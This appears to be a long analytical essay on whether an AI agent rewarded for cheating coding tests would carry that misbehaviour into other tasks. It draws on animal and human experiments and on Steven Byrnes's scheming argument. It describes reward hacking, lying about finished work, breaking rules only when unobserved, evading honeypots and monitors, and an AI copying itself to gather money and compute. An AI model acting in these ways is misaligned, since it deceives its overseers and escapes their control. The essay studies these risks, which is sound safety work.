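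Continued learning could narrow or broaden the misbehavior, depending on the reward function. If the reward function penalizes harm in every task except the coding tests, the misbehavior should shrink until only the rewarded cheating remains. If it rewards undetected cheating in any task, the misbehavior should spread far beyond the coding tests, though this would no longer be spillover, because the cheating would be rewarded directly.

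But the agent can only learn from what it tries. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he thinks an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. An agent that still dislikes hurting people might refuse tasks that reward hurting them, and so keep that aversion. Avoidance would also preserve a bad lesson. If the coding agent has learned to expect that admitting failure always goes badly, it will stop admitting failure and won't discover that its users would have rewarded it for telling the truth.

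## Rewarded misbehavior in animals and people

How much of the credit for a rewarded misdeed goes to features shared with other situations depends on how the learner represents those situations, so we can't work it out from the update rule alone. Experiments on people and animals give some idea. Psychologists have rewarded boys for punching a doll and students for giving electric shocks, then observed how they behaved when neither act was rewarded. Many experiments on rats measure more carefully how much learned behavior carries over from one place to another, though they study lever pressing rather than misdeeds.

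### Habits and goal-directed actions

An animal may repeat an often-rewarded act either to get the reward or out of habit. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an act is goal-directed if the animal knows what it leads to and wants that outcome at the time. A habit is a well-practiced response that a situation triggers, whether or not the animal still wants the outcome that used to follow.

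Experimenters can test whether an animal is acting to get a reward or out of habit by making it dislike the reward. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take the lever away and give the rat pellets followed by an injection that makes it ill, until it dislikes them. Finally, they return the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets. If the rat presses less than rats that never connected the pellets with illness, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it presses just as much, it had been pressing out of habit.

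Thrailkill and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, found that habits weakened when the animal moved to a different box, but goal-directed pressing carried over well. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews this work and later experiments from his laboratory. In one of the later experiments, rats learned to press in one box, practiced in a second until pressing was a habit there, and then moved to a third that looked, smelled and felt different. In the third box, they pressed less if the experimenters had spoiled the pellets, so the behavior had become goal-directed again.

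The coding agent could likewise print the expected answers out of habit, because seeing a coding test triggers that response, or because it wants the tests to pass and knows that this will work. If it cheated out of habit, it would mostly stop when it moved on to other work. If it cheated to pass, it would still want to pass and would look for whatever achieved that in the new task. Habit therefore limits value spread. Learned opportunism requires goal-directed cheating, because an opportunist has to know what its cheating achieves. But the rats had the same lever in every box, so their behavior shows that an act can carry over to a new place and doesn't show that one kind of misdeed leads to another.

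A brain-like AGI would plan with a world model, so its cheating would probably be goal-directed at first. Whether it stayed that way might depend on how reliably cheating paid. In experiments that Bouton describes, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever while a tone was on. When every tone brought at least one pellet, pressing became a habit. When only a random half of the tones did, it remained goal-directed, although both groups had earned the same number of pellets. In a related experiment with unreliable tones, pressing was still goal-directed after more than a thousand rewarded presses, whereas about 360 can be enough to create a habit when there is no tone. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. If so, a cheat that fools the checker only some of the time is more likely to remain a deliberate strategy. (The effect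 depends on the signal. When the lever itself appeared at the start of each trial, both schedules produced habits.)

Bouton also concludes more generally from his research that what an animal learns first tends to carry over to new places, while a later lesson that conflicts with it tends to stay where the animal learned it. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will stop if pressing brings a shock, but it may start again if moved to another box.

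The order of the coding agent's training would therefore matter. If it first learned to dislike rule-breaking, and only later learned that rule-breaking is rewarded in coding tests, much of its dislike should return on other tasks. Its aversion would then weaken less on those tasks than in the booking example, where the lost aversion to harm accounted for half of the misdeed's higher value on a new task. But if the agent learned to cheat first and its trainers punished cheating afterward, the cheating should return. The first prediction is less secure, because Bouton's examples mostly involve withholding a reward or adding a punishment, not rewarding something the animal already disliked.

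Learned expectations may carry over to new settings better than learned actions do. Bouton, Todd and León (2014) note in *Contextual Control of Discriminated Operant Behavior* that changing an animal's surroundings can weaken a response that earned reward, but often doesn't weaken the animal's learned reaction to a signal, such as a tone that predicts food. By analogy, an agent that stopped performing a rewarded misbehavior in a new setting might still respond favorably to signs that a checker was easy to fool.

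The division between habits and goals is less clear than these results suggest. *Stimulus control of habits* points out that the standard test identifies a habit by the absence of an effect. This is weak evidence because an experiment can miss an effect for many reasons. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats responded at about the same rate in three boxes, but in the one where they had eaten junk food, they stopped adjusting their choices to the current value of the food. They hadn't learned the responses in that box, so a setting can make behavior less sensitive to its consequences for reasons unrelated to practice.

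In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) found that rats considered the reward's value in the middle of training but not at the beginning or the end. In the paper's full title, they call the rats' early choices "generalized action selection". If misbehavior develops the same way, an agent's first few rewarded cheats could generalize more widely than later ones.

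Habits are difficult to produce in people in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. In one experiment, people learned responses that avoided certain outcomes. They reduced a response by an average of 74% when its outcome no longer mattered, compared with 2% when the outcome still mattered, and extra training made no significant difference. Bouton thinks some of these people may have formed habits that something in the procedure then switched off. Either way, the people in such studies mostly acted with an outcome in mind, as a planning agent would.

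### Rewarding aggression

In 1963, Richard Walters and Murray Brown reported an experiment in which they rewarded boys with marbles for punching a doll. Some boys earned a marble for every punch, and others for only some punches. The boys later played rough, competitive games with another child. Those who had earned marbles for only some punches were more aggressive than the others.

Value spread is the simplest explanation. Punching a doll and punching a child involve the same movement, and that movement had gained value from being rewarded with marbles. The result also matches the coding agent's situation in one respect, since the rewarded act was fairly harmless and the later acts were not.

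The boys with the most reliable rewards weren't the most aggressive, which is odd because their punches should have gained the most value under the simple update rule. But animals rewarded only intermittently also keep responding for longer after the rewards stop. Bouton's experiments with tones suggest another possible explanation, that unreliable rewards may have kept the boys' punching goal-directed and so made it easier to carry into a game. Reward hacks often work only some of the time, so it would be useful to know which explanation is right.

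Children can also learn aggression by watching adults, without being rewarded for it. In 1961, Albert Bandura had children watch an adult beat up an inflatable doll. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bandura and Bobo*, the children copied the adult's kicks and mallet blows and also thought of new attacks, such as throwing darts at the doll or aiming a toy gun at it. An adult who hands out marbles for punching also shows a boy that punching is acceptable, and a boy who cares what adults think may apply that lesson more widely than he would if he only wanted the marbles. A brain-like AGI without social drives would care about adults' approval only if that approval predicted reward.

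Experiments with adults tested whether aggression spreads between actions and words. Geen and Pigg (1970) reported that students praised for shocking another person later gave more aggressive replies in a word-association test. Parke, Ewall and Slaby (1972) looked for spread in the opposite direction. They praised 51 male students for choosing and saying aggressive, neutral or helpful words, then gave each a chance to shock someone. Their title, *Hostile and helpful verbalizations as regulators of nonverbal aggression*, indicates that they treat both kind and hostile words as influences on physical aggression.

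People who have just been giving shocks may say more aggressive words only because they are still thinking about aggression. Psychologists call this priming, and it requires no change in what a person values. If value did spread from pressing a shock button to saying aggressive words, it spread through their meaning, because the two acts don't resemble each other. We would expect this in an agent whose world model classes many different acts as "hurting people". Aggressive words also gain the speaker nothing, so if priming doesn't explain them, they might suggest a change of character. Testing people a week later would help to rule out priming.

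Another problem is that losing a reward can itself make people aggressive. In *An extinction-induced increase in an aggressive response with humans*, Kelly and Hake (1970) paid nine teenagers for pulling a knob. The teenagers could also stop an unpleasant tone, either by pressing a button or by punching a padded cushion, which took far more force. They became more aggressive when the money stopped. A boy who has just stopped earning marbles might therefore be rougher in a game because he is frustrated, whatever he had done to earn them. Comparing him with boys who earned marbles for something harmless and then stopped earning them would help address this problem. For the same reason, the coding agent's spillover should be compared with that of an agent rewarded only for honest work.

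Harm can arise even when no harmful act has earned a reward. In *Contingency Adduction of "Symbolic Aggression" by Pigeons*, four pigeons learned to peck two keys that raised or lowered the amount of work they had to do for food. The experimenters then changed the keys so that they affected the workload of a pigeon next door instead. The title calls the resulting behavior "symbolic aggression", though the pigeons needn't have understood what they were doing to their neighbors. Similarly, a trick that the coding agent learned in a sandbox, where it affected only the agent's own work, might harm people after deployment.

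### Two months of violent video games

If rewarded violence readily turned people violent, we would expect some sign of it in people who play violent video games, where they commit far more violent acts than a boy could against a doll. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* with 90 adults who had played few or no games in the previous six months. They randomly assigned them to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3*, or nothing. *Grand Theft Auto V* rewards players for using violence to advance, while *The Sims 3* is a peaceful simulation of everyday life. Of the 77 people who returned for testing after two months, 25 had played the violent game, for an average of 35 hours.

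The researchers took 52 measures of aggression, empathy, impulsiveness, mood and mental control before the two months began, just after they ended, and two months later. They compared the violent-game players with each of the other groups in 208 statistical tests, about ten of which should have been significant by chance. Eight tests were significant, but only three of those suggested that the game did harm, and none of the eight remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

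One of the three shows why it helped to include a group that played nothing. In a word-completion task, which measures how readily aggressive words come to mind, the *Grand Theft Auto* players' average score rose from 0.11 to 0.19, while the *Sims* players' rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. This somewhat resembles Geen and Pigg's finding, but the average score of the group that played nothing also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the game probably didn't cause the rise.

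The study could still have missed a small effect. Kühn and colleagues calculate that each of their tests could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.16, or 0.22 after the strictest correction. Their Bayesian analysis only slightly favored the absence of an effect. They also used questionnaires and computer tasks, and did not measure how people treated one another outside the laboratory.

Meta-analyses disagree about how strongly violent games affect aggression. According to Kühn and colleagues, two meta-analyses found average correlations of 0.18 and 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behavior in experiments. In the experiments covered by two major reviews, people played for an average of 22 minutes, and most took the tests directly afterward. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined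 studies that followed young people over time. It found a correlation of 0.059 across 28 samples with about 21,000 participants, which would account for about a third of one percent of the variation in aggression.

*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* and *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* both defend the view that violent games increase aggression. They argue that some studies will inevitably miss the effect because it typically isn't large. This is reasonable, and Kühn's experiment was far too small to detect a correlation of 0.059. But the argument works only if the effect is modest. Even a correlation of 0.19 would account for less than 4% of the variation in aggression. That is hard to compare with the change in the insecure-code models, but it doesn't suggest that players become cruel in general.

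The study is some evidence against character change and weakened aversion, since its questionnaires on hostility, empathy and moral disengagement should have detected a large shift in either. It is little evidence against opportunism, because an opportunist has no reason to admit to anything on a questionnaire, and none of the tests offered a reward for hurting someone undetected.

The most likely reason the misbehavior doesn't spread is that players know nobody gets hurt. In terms of the booking example, the feature "harm to a person" is inactive, so the reward can't change its weight. The game resembles the control condition in which users had asked for insecure code. The coding agent that deletes a real patient's record would lack this protection against spread. It might have the protection during training if it believed the hospital was simulated, but it could then do real harm later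 by mistaking a real hospital for another simulation.

### Lies that grow

People who commit fraud often say that they began with small lies. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, reproduced this pattern in a laboratory. They showed participants photographs of glass jars of pennies and asked them to advise a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. In some rounds, an overestimate would benefit the participant at the partner's expense. In others, it would benefit both, or benefit the partner at the participant's expense. The researchers also ran rounds in which accuracy paid best, so they could estimate what each participant believed and measure the size of lies in pounds without needing participants to admit to them.

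Over 60 trials, the 55 participants' lies grew when lying benefited them, but they hardly lied when it cost them money. In a second experiment, 25 people sometimes lied when this helped only their partner and cost the liar nothing, but those lies didn't grow significantly. So repetition alone didn't make lies larger, and the liar also had to benefit.

The researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants in the first experiment, focusing on a region, mostly the amygdala, that responds strongly to emotional events. As a round of selfish lying went on, this region responded less to each pound of dishonesty. A larger drop on one trial predicted a larger increase in the size of the next lie.

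Garrett and colleagues think that an unpleasant feeling normally restrains people from lying and fades as they repeat the lie. They cite a 1964 experiment in which students who responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. This is the best evidence in people for something like weakened aversion. They are cautious about inferring emotions from brain activity, but saw no similar decline in the nucleus accumbens, a region more closely associated with pleasure.

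However, reward prediction errors don't explain the decline well. Participants received no feedback during the task, and the researchers paid them only at the end, for one randomly chosen trial, so no payment could have surprised them earlier. The feeling seems to have faded simply through repetition, as people react less to an unpleasant picture each time they see it. The update rule has no equivalent of this, so a brain-like AGI would become hardened in the same way only if its programmers gave it an innate discomfort that fades with repetition, either intentionally or by copying the brain closely.

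Opportunism could also explain these results. Each unchallenged lie gave participants another reason to think nobody was checking, and their amygdala might have responded less because they were less afraid of getting caught. This would explain why only lies that benefited the liar grew. The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by announcing halfway through that they would check some of the estimates. Participants who had been lying more because they felt safe should then have told much smaller lies, while those who had stopped minding would have changed more slowly.

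These results don't show spillover, because all the lies were told in the same task. Garrett and colleagues suggest that the same process might lead to escalating violence or risk-taking, but they didn't test whether people who had lied about pennies became more dishonest about anything else. Raliza Stoyanova of Wellcome, which helped fund the research, said in Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’* (2016) that future work would have to establish whether a blunted emotional response was involved and whether other kinds of behavior would escalate too. An agent that told ever larger lies about test results but stayed honest about everything else would still be a serious problem, though a different one from emergent misalignment.

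### Rewarding effort reduces cheating

In 1983, Robert Eisenberger and Fred Masterson did test transfer to cheating on another task, although they rewarded good behavior instead of bad. They gave some college students difficult problems and others easy ones, then gave all of them anagrams on which they could cheat. The students who had worked on the difficult problems cheated less.

In *Learned industriousness* (1992), Eisenberger explains such results by supposing that effort produces a normally unpleasant sensation. When hard work earns a reward, the sensation gains some value and becomes less unpleasant. Because hard work feels similar in quite different tasks, that value carries over, and people become more willing to work hard at other things. In *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control* (1985), Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson compared children rewarded for high effort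 with children rewarded for low effort. Their title reports an increase in self-control, which they measured by whether a child chose a larger reward that took more work over a smaller one that took less. The training doesn't always succeed, though, and in at least one experiment it reduced later effort.

The students who cheated less may have become more willing to work rather than more honest, since cheating on an anagram saves work and is less tempting to someone who doesn't mind working. If Eisenberger is right, the training should do little to prevent a lie that takes more effort than telling the truth, such as inventing a detailed alibi. Comparing difficult problems with easy ones also leaves it unclear how much of the difference came from hard work reducing cheating and how much from easy rewards increasing it.

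The second possibility is the worrying one for the coding agent. Each time the agent earned a reward by printing the expected answers, it would also learn that avoiding work is rewarded, and it might then take shortcuts in tasks that have nothing to do with tests. This would lead to careless reports and skipped safety checks before it led to violence. A possible remedy is to reward the agent for solving difficult problems honestly. But this would work through the sensation of effort only if the agent had something comparable, such as a built-in penalty for long computations that reward could outweigh.

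### How the agent would differ from a rat or a student

Misbehavior could probably spread further in a brain-like AGI than it does in animals, because animals lack most of the concepts that would connect one misdeed with another. A rat can recognize a lever in a new box, but it presumably can't recognize that pressing a lever and stealing from a cage mate are both against the rules. An AGI that knew a great deal about people could easily make that connection, whether or not it cared about the rules.

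People do have those concepts, but they also have social drives and a self-image, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these from those of reward. A boy who punches a doll for marbles may start to see himself as tough, or may feel guilty and be kinder afterward. An AGI might have neither reaction, so its spillover could be greater or smaller than a person's, depending on which reaction is stronger in people.

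People also start with a lifetime of experience. An adult who plays *Grand Theft Auto* has spent decades learning that hitting people in the street has bad consequences, and 35 hours of play won't outweigh that. He has already learned to tell a game from a street the way a pigeon learns which part of a scene matters, from examples where the behavior wasn't rewarded. If most of an AGI's experience were cheating on coding tests, it would have no such background to limit the cheating to tests. If it had first spent years doing varied work where honesty was rewarded, it would be more like the adult, and Bouton's principle about first lessons would be some reason to expect it to be honest again outside the tests.

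The aggression experiments deserve less weight than their number suggests. Parke and colleagues divided 51 men among three conditions (about 17 in each if the groups were equal), and Kelly and Hake studied only nine teenagers. Small experiments detect only large effects, so when journals prefer positive results, published effects tend to be too large. Longer and larger studies of video games found small effects or none, but they don't directly replicate these experiments because violence in a game has no real victim.

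These experiments also differ from the coding agent's case in a way that larger samples wouldn't change. Walters and Brown handed out marbles for punches they wanted to see, and Geen and Pigg praised shocks they had asked for. Because the experimenters noticed and approved of every act, their subjects had no reason to learn that misbehavior is rewarded when nobody notices. The coding agent gets its reward because its overseers fail to notice what it has done.

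## Whether undetected rule-breaking would become a general aim

An agent that earns reward because nobody noticed its cheating may learn that undetected cheating brings reward. Steven Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would learn this under almost any reward function now in use, and would apply it far beyond coding tests. He calls the result scheming, which means pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to do something egregiously bad. By his definition, an AI is still scheming if it always behaves well only because it never finds such an opportunity.

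### The argument step by step

The argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* goes roughly like this:

1. Almost every reward function in use is behaviorist, so it takes no account of the agent's thoughts.
2. No overseer catches every violation.
3. Training therefore reinforces "follow rules" inconsistently and "follow rules unless undetected" consistently, and the agent's motivation settles on the latter.
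4. A capable planner applies that motivation to new and larger opportunities.

Developers train many AI systems with rewards that don't depend on why the system acted as it did. Researchers who train game-playing agents typically reward the outcome they want, such as a high score. Chatbot developers often train a separate model on examples of good and bad answers, then use its scores as the reward.

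The same goes for a newer proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, which Byrnes criticizes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). They suggest that someone who wants to get fitter could have an AI whose reward depends on her heart rate, sleep and steps, with her own feedback adjusting the mix. An AI that bullied her into exercising and into giving good feedback could earn as much as one that cared about her health. (There are exceptions, such as rewards for curiosity and, Byrnes thinks, people's innate social drives.)

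The second step follows partly from how trial-and-error learning works. An agent can't learn a rule from reward without sometimes breaking it, and its overseers would have to catch even borderline violations, such as failing to mention something that was only just worth mentioning.

The last step requires an agent that plans. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that will achieve what it wants. The search uses any means available, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes's usual example is an AI in a laboratory that wants a copy of itself running elsewhere, amassing money and computing power. The copy would help with almost any goal; if the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, for example, the copy could pay for experiments and ghostwriters.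 An agent could therefore want something catastrophic without malice. Byrnes admits that this part of the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always produce the strategy that would earn the most reward.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose breaking a rule gives a reward of +1 when nobody sees it and −1 when somebody does. When nobody sees the violation, rule-breaking is the only active feature, so the update rule brings its weight to +1. When somebody sees it, the weights on rule-breaking and being seen must add up to −1, so the weight on being seen settles at −2. The agent then values unseen rule-breaking in a new task at +1 and no longer has any dislike of rule-breaking.

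The result changes with the agent's experience, as the table shows.

| Experience in training | Rule-breaking | Being seen | Unseen rule-breaking in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers see some violations and miss others | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| The same, but a seen violation yields −9 | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| As in the first row, but honest work also earns 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Overseers see every violation | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
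| Overseers see 90% of violations, and the agent has no concept of being seen | about −0.8 | none | about −0.8 |

Harsher punishment changes only the weight the agent puts on being seen. If q is the agent's estimate of the chance that somebody will see a violation, it values the violation at 1 − 2q under the milder punishment and 1 − 10q under the harsher one. The harsher punishment therefore deters it more, because the violation is worth committing only if q is below 1/10, rather than 1/2. But the agent values a violation it is sure nobody will see at 1 under either punishment.

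If honest work gets as much reward as cheating, training credits the reward to the task itself, and rule-breaking ends up with a weight of 0. The agent then neither likes nor dislikes breaking rules, and would do it whenever it had something to gain. This resembles the "callous indifference" that Byrnes expects.

The result is more hopeful if overseers see every violation. If the two weights also have equal learning rates, punishment lowers both equally, and the agent dislikes rule-breaking even when nobody is watching. But with a learning rate of 0.1, eight undetected violations turn this dislike into a very slight liking, even if many punishments follow each one.

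One gap in this argument is that an agent that dislikes rule-breaking will rarely break rules knowingly. Its undetected violations will mostly be accidents and borderline cases, and if it doesn't think of an act as a violation, being rewarded for the act won't make rule-breaking itself more appealing. Byrnes expects the agent to see the pattern eventually, because knowing which violations get punished is so useful for predicting reward. That is plausible for an agent that commits many kinds of violation, but a cautious agent might commit too few to learn much from them.

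### Whether punishment would teach the agent to dislike rule-breaking

Overseers could set up fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes argues that this wouldn't remove the desire to misbehave, using the example of a prisoner who has often been punished but still leaves during a riot.

Byrnes explains the failure by supposing that the agent has one concept for breaking rules and getting away with it, which it likes, and another for breaking rules and getting caught, which it dislikes. When it falls for a honeypot, it learns that this opportunity belonged under the second concept. He compares this to buying a bad scone: you still like good scones, but you look more carefully before you buy the next one. Byrnes still wants developers to use honeypots to check whether training has worked, but not as the main way of making an AI safe.

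The prisoner differs from the coding agent in that he wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas the agent has no desire to break rules until it has gained something by breaking them. If it fell for honeypots early in training and its overseers caught it every time, it would at first acquire a real dislike of rule-breaking, as in the fourth row of the table. The wide generalization from shocks in Norbury's experiment also suggests that such a dislike could spread. However, the agent also wants to pass its tests. This desire is more like the prisoner's desire for freedom, and punishing the agent's attempts to cheat wouldn't weaken it.

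Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. He thinks people find this intuitive because most of us have innate social drives that make us want to follow norms for their own sake. In support, he cites psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others but only made them better at faking empathy. An agent that is honest for long enough could still form a habit of honesty and might not consider lying at all. But a habit wouldn't be much protection against a planner that will sooner or later think of lying.

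### Whether the simpler rule would win

Learning algorithms often favor simple solutions, so an agent might learn "follow rules" rather than the more complex "follow rules unless undetected". Byrnes replies that game-playing agents already learn exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they are blue. The simpler rule could win if both fit the evidence equally well, but here the agent has learned from experience that undetected violations bring reward.

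I think the reply is right about complexity but overlooks that a blue ghost is visible on the screen, while an agent usually has to guess whether anyone will notice what it does. An agent that guessed badly would keep getting punished, and might do better by following the simple rule. So the exception for undetected rule-breaking should become more attractive as the agent gets better at predicting what its overseers will notice.

 

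### Why today's chatbots don't settle the question

Developers have trained chatbots with behaviorist rewards for years, and the chatbots show no obvious desire to launch coups. Byrnes gives two main reasons why this is little evidence about a brain-like AGI. First, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making a chatbot polite and helpful, is a weak form of reinforcement learning. It adds little to the model's abilities, and developers have to limit how far it changes the model, or the model may exploit an odd flaw in the reward and produce strings like "bean bean bean bean bean". A brain-like AGI with similar limits on its learning couldn't do much that is impressive. Second, this training rewards short-term results, which gives a model little reason to seek power over a longer period.

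He is less reassured by training on tasks with checkable answers, because the resulting models often lie and cheat. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. We would expect misbehavior on such tasks if it is useful only when honest work falls short. But this behavior isn't scheming, a point Byrnes makes about OpenAI's o3, whose lies he considers so obvious that developers know how to train them away.

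So neither good behavior nor crude misbehavior in current models is much evidence about whether his argument is right. That may be a fair assessment, but it leaves the argument largely untested, which is a reason to be less confident than he is when he calls such reward functions "doomed".

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* was more optimistic about systems built from language models. The commenter thought there was a more than 50% chance that training a model to have a good character, and continuing that training as the model learned, would outweigh the pressure toward ruthlessness. They argued that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes replied that an AI which keeps inventing new fields needs some objective for judging which ideas are worth keeping, and that learning from this objective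 would gradually dilute whatever niceness the AI started with. Even if the commenter is right, a brain-like AGI would not start with such a character.

### Objections from Rohin Shah and others

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Byrnes's essay that rewards always depend on actions over some limited period, so an agent should learn to seek power secretly only if this increases its reward within that period, which is currently short. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten, because many valuable tasks depend on long-term memory. Byrnes replied that a planner can plan further ahead than the length of its training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. The example shows that long-term plans can arise without long-term training, but not that training on short tasks will reliably produce them.

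Shah also favors myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which trains an agent to care only about short-term results while an overseer with a longer view decides which actions to approve. Byrnes rejects this mainly because he thinks it would make the agent much less capable. He had also worried that such an agent might develop long-term desires by accident. Shah answered that this worry justified saying "this might happen", but not that the approach is doomed. Byrnes agreed and moved the worry to a footnote.

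Byrnes and Shah disagreed most about oversight. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, had suggested in 2022 that the reward function should get smarter along with the agent, which Byrnes took to mean using AI assistants to catch misbehavior. Byrnes objected that the assistants would be imperfect and would end up scheming too. Shah replied that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He added that they needn't be schemers, because developers could start with a trustworthy human overseer and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. He complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI would be perfectly capable and the helpful ones full of flaws.

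Byrnes accepted that the point about starting from a human validly answered what he had written, and he rewrote his reply, though he rejects the plan for other reasons. He now concedes that assistants might stop an equally powerful AI from sliding very far from small deceptions toward serious ones, and he puts less emphasis on his claim that it would naturally slide all the way. After a comment from Jeremy Gillen, he also corrected a sentence that wrongly implied an AI would be harmless if it couldn't develop complicated preferences.

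Byrnes did not give up the narrower claim that the AI would love to escape control if it were confident of not getting caught. The last row of the table helps show where he and Shah disagree. Shah's point is that imperfect oversight can keep an agent well behaved if it can't predict which violations its overseers will miss, because breaking rules is then too risky. But an agent that understands why it sometimes escaped punishment can imagine a case where nobody would ever find out, and if it plans ahead, it will value that case highly. Shah's standard may be enough to control the agent's behavior, but Byrnes is asking about its desires.

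Byrnes thinks an AI that has got away with trivial violations will want to get away with enormous ones. He compares it to a child who loves being high up on a play structure and sincerely says he would like to go to outer space. You could easily stop him from going to space, but to stop him from wanting to, you would have to keep him off every hill, tree and climbing frame.

The analogy makes it plausible that a desire can grow far beyond the experiences that caused it. But enormous violations usually have features that trivial ones lack, such as serious harm to people. If overseers caught every seriously harmful act in training, the agent might keep a real dislike of harm that outweighed its desire to break rules undetected. This would be only partial protection, because an agent that quietly gathers money and computing power may not hurt anyone at first.

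One commenter proposed having the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract a large margin, perhaps five standard deviations, from the reward. Strange plans would then score badly until the agent found a safe way to learn more about them. This could help when an unusual situation causes an absurdly high reward. It would help less with an undetected violation, which may look like ordinary good work and so create little uncertainty.

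### How an opportunist would differ from an emergently misaligned model

Emergently misaligned models often behave in obviously bad ways. Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans mentions models that suggested stealing cargo from ships, added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party, and wrote a story about killing Einstein in his crib. A model that had learned to be opportunistic would have good reason to avoid such responses, because they would gain it nothing and would alarm its developers. If asked whether it would seize power if it could get away with it, it would say no, just as an honest agent would.

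Ordinary tests should therefore catch emergent misalignment much more easily, though they can miss it too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that several methods of suppressing emergent misalignment removed the misbehavior from the standard test, but it came back when prompts resembled the original training. Testers can look for such misbehavior by recreating the training situation, whereas to catch an opportunist they would need to convince it that nobody was watching.

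Developers usually fix problems by training an agent, seeing what it does, and changing the reward or the training tasks if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and making money, until an agent is capable enough to plan around their interventions. Developers would soon retrain an agent that recommends hiring a hitman, but they would have no reason to change one that misbehaves only when it won't be noticed. Their testing can therefore repeat, on a larger scale, the pattern of rewards that made that agent an opportunist.

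No experiment has shown an AI as thoroughly opportunistic as the one Byrnes describes. Yudelson and Ivanov's reward-hacking models also cheated when tested in chess against the program Stockfish, which suggests they had learned something broader than a few coding tricks, but they generally didn't search very hard for exploits. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested testing the models with prompts like those used in training, in case any broader misalignment appeared only there. That would be a poor test for opportunism, though it would work well for misbehavior tied to a familiar context.

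### Whether a model playing a villain is as dangerous

Some safety researchers consider emergent misalignment a minor danger compared with sabotage by an AI that has something to gain from it. They argue that a model playing a villain still draws mostly on human text, which probably limits it to roughly human abilities. Its bad traits also appear together, which suggests that it isn't pursuing any bad goal very effectively, because an AI that was serious about one would pretend to be perfectly aligned.

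Others reply that a model could take on a villainous character who wants power, and that this character would have the same reasons as any other agent to deceive its overseers. One of Anthropic's misaligned models did sabotage safety research. Playing a character also doesn't obviously limit a model to human abilities, since today's assistants know things that no person in their training data knew, such as how to call particular software tools. On this view, the danger comes from a character, so developers could reduce it by training the model to act like a nice person or by changing the characters it reads about.

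Both sides could be right about different systems. A bad character might be enough to make a language model dangerous, especially if later training made it more capable without changing the character. Sabotage for gain is the greater concern in a brain-like AGI, which would not have learned villainous characters by imitation. At equal ability, an opportunist would also be more dangerous than a system with a bad character, because it would choose when to act and give less warning. But researchers have repeatedly produced emergent misalignment, while the case for a general aim of undetected rule-breaking still rests mostly on argument.

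If that argument is correct, an agent rewarded only for honest solutions on coding tests could also become an opportunist, because it would still get away with small violations in the rest of its work. Spillover could therefore be small even if both this agent and the one that cheated were dangerous. Rewarded cheating would probably make an agent an opportunist sooner, by giving it many clear examples of violations that led to reward, but removing the flaws from the coding tests would not be enough to prevent opportunism.

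## What sympathy, pride and self-image would change

In the example so far, only a learned aversion discourages the coding agent from deleting a patient's record, and reward can wear that aversion down. Most people would feel bad about the patient even if nobody found out. Byrnes thinks people have innate drives that make harm to others unpleasant, and that programmers could put something similar in an AGI's reward function. This would make some kinds of spillover less likely. But it would also give the agent a self-image, which would create a new way for its character to change.

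### Two social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes places people's innate drives in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few other areas, separate from the parts of the brain that learn. Sympathy Reward, which he describes in *Social drives 1* (2025), is pleasure at the thought that a friend or someone you admire feels good, and displeasure at the thought that they feel bad. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the other person is thinking about you. It makes you want your friends to like you, to credit you for helping them and not to blame you for hurting them.

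Byrnes believes that both reactions reverse when the brain classes someone as an enemy, so that people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. He would leave these enemy reactions out of an AGI, most simply by making it class everyone as a friend. One commenter on his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) suspected that the reactions to friends and enemies share a structure and that a capable system would resist attempts to separate them. A commenter on *Social drives 1* points out that people can feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, so the human reactions may not always reverse in this way.

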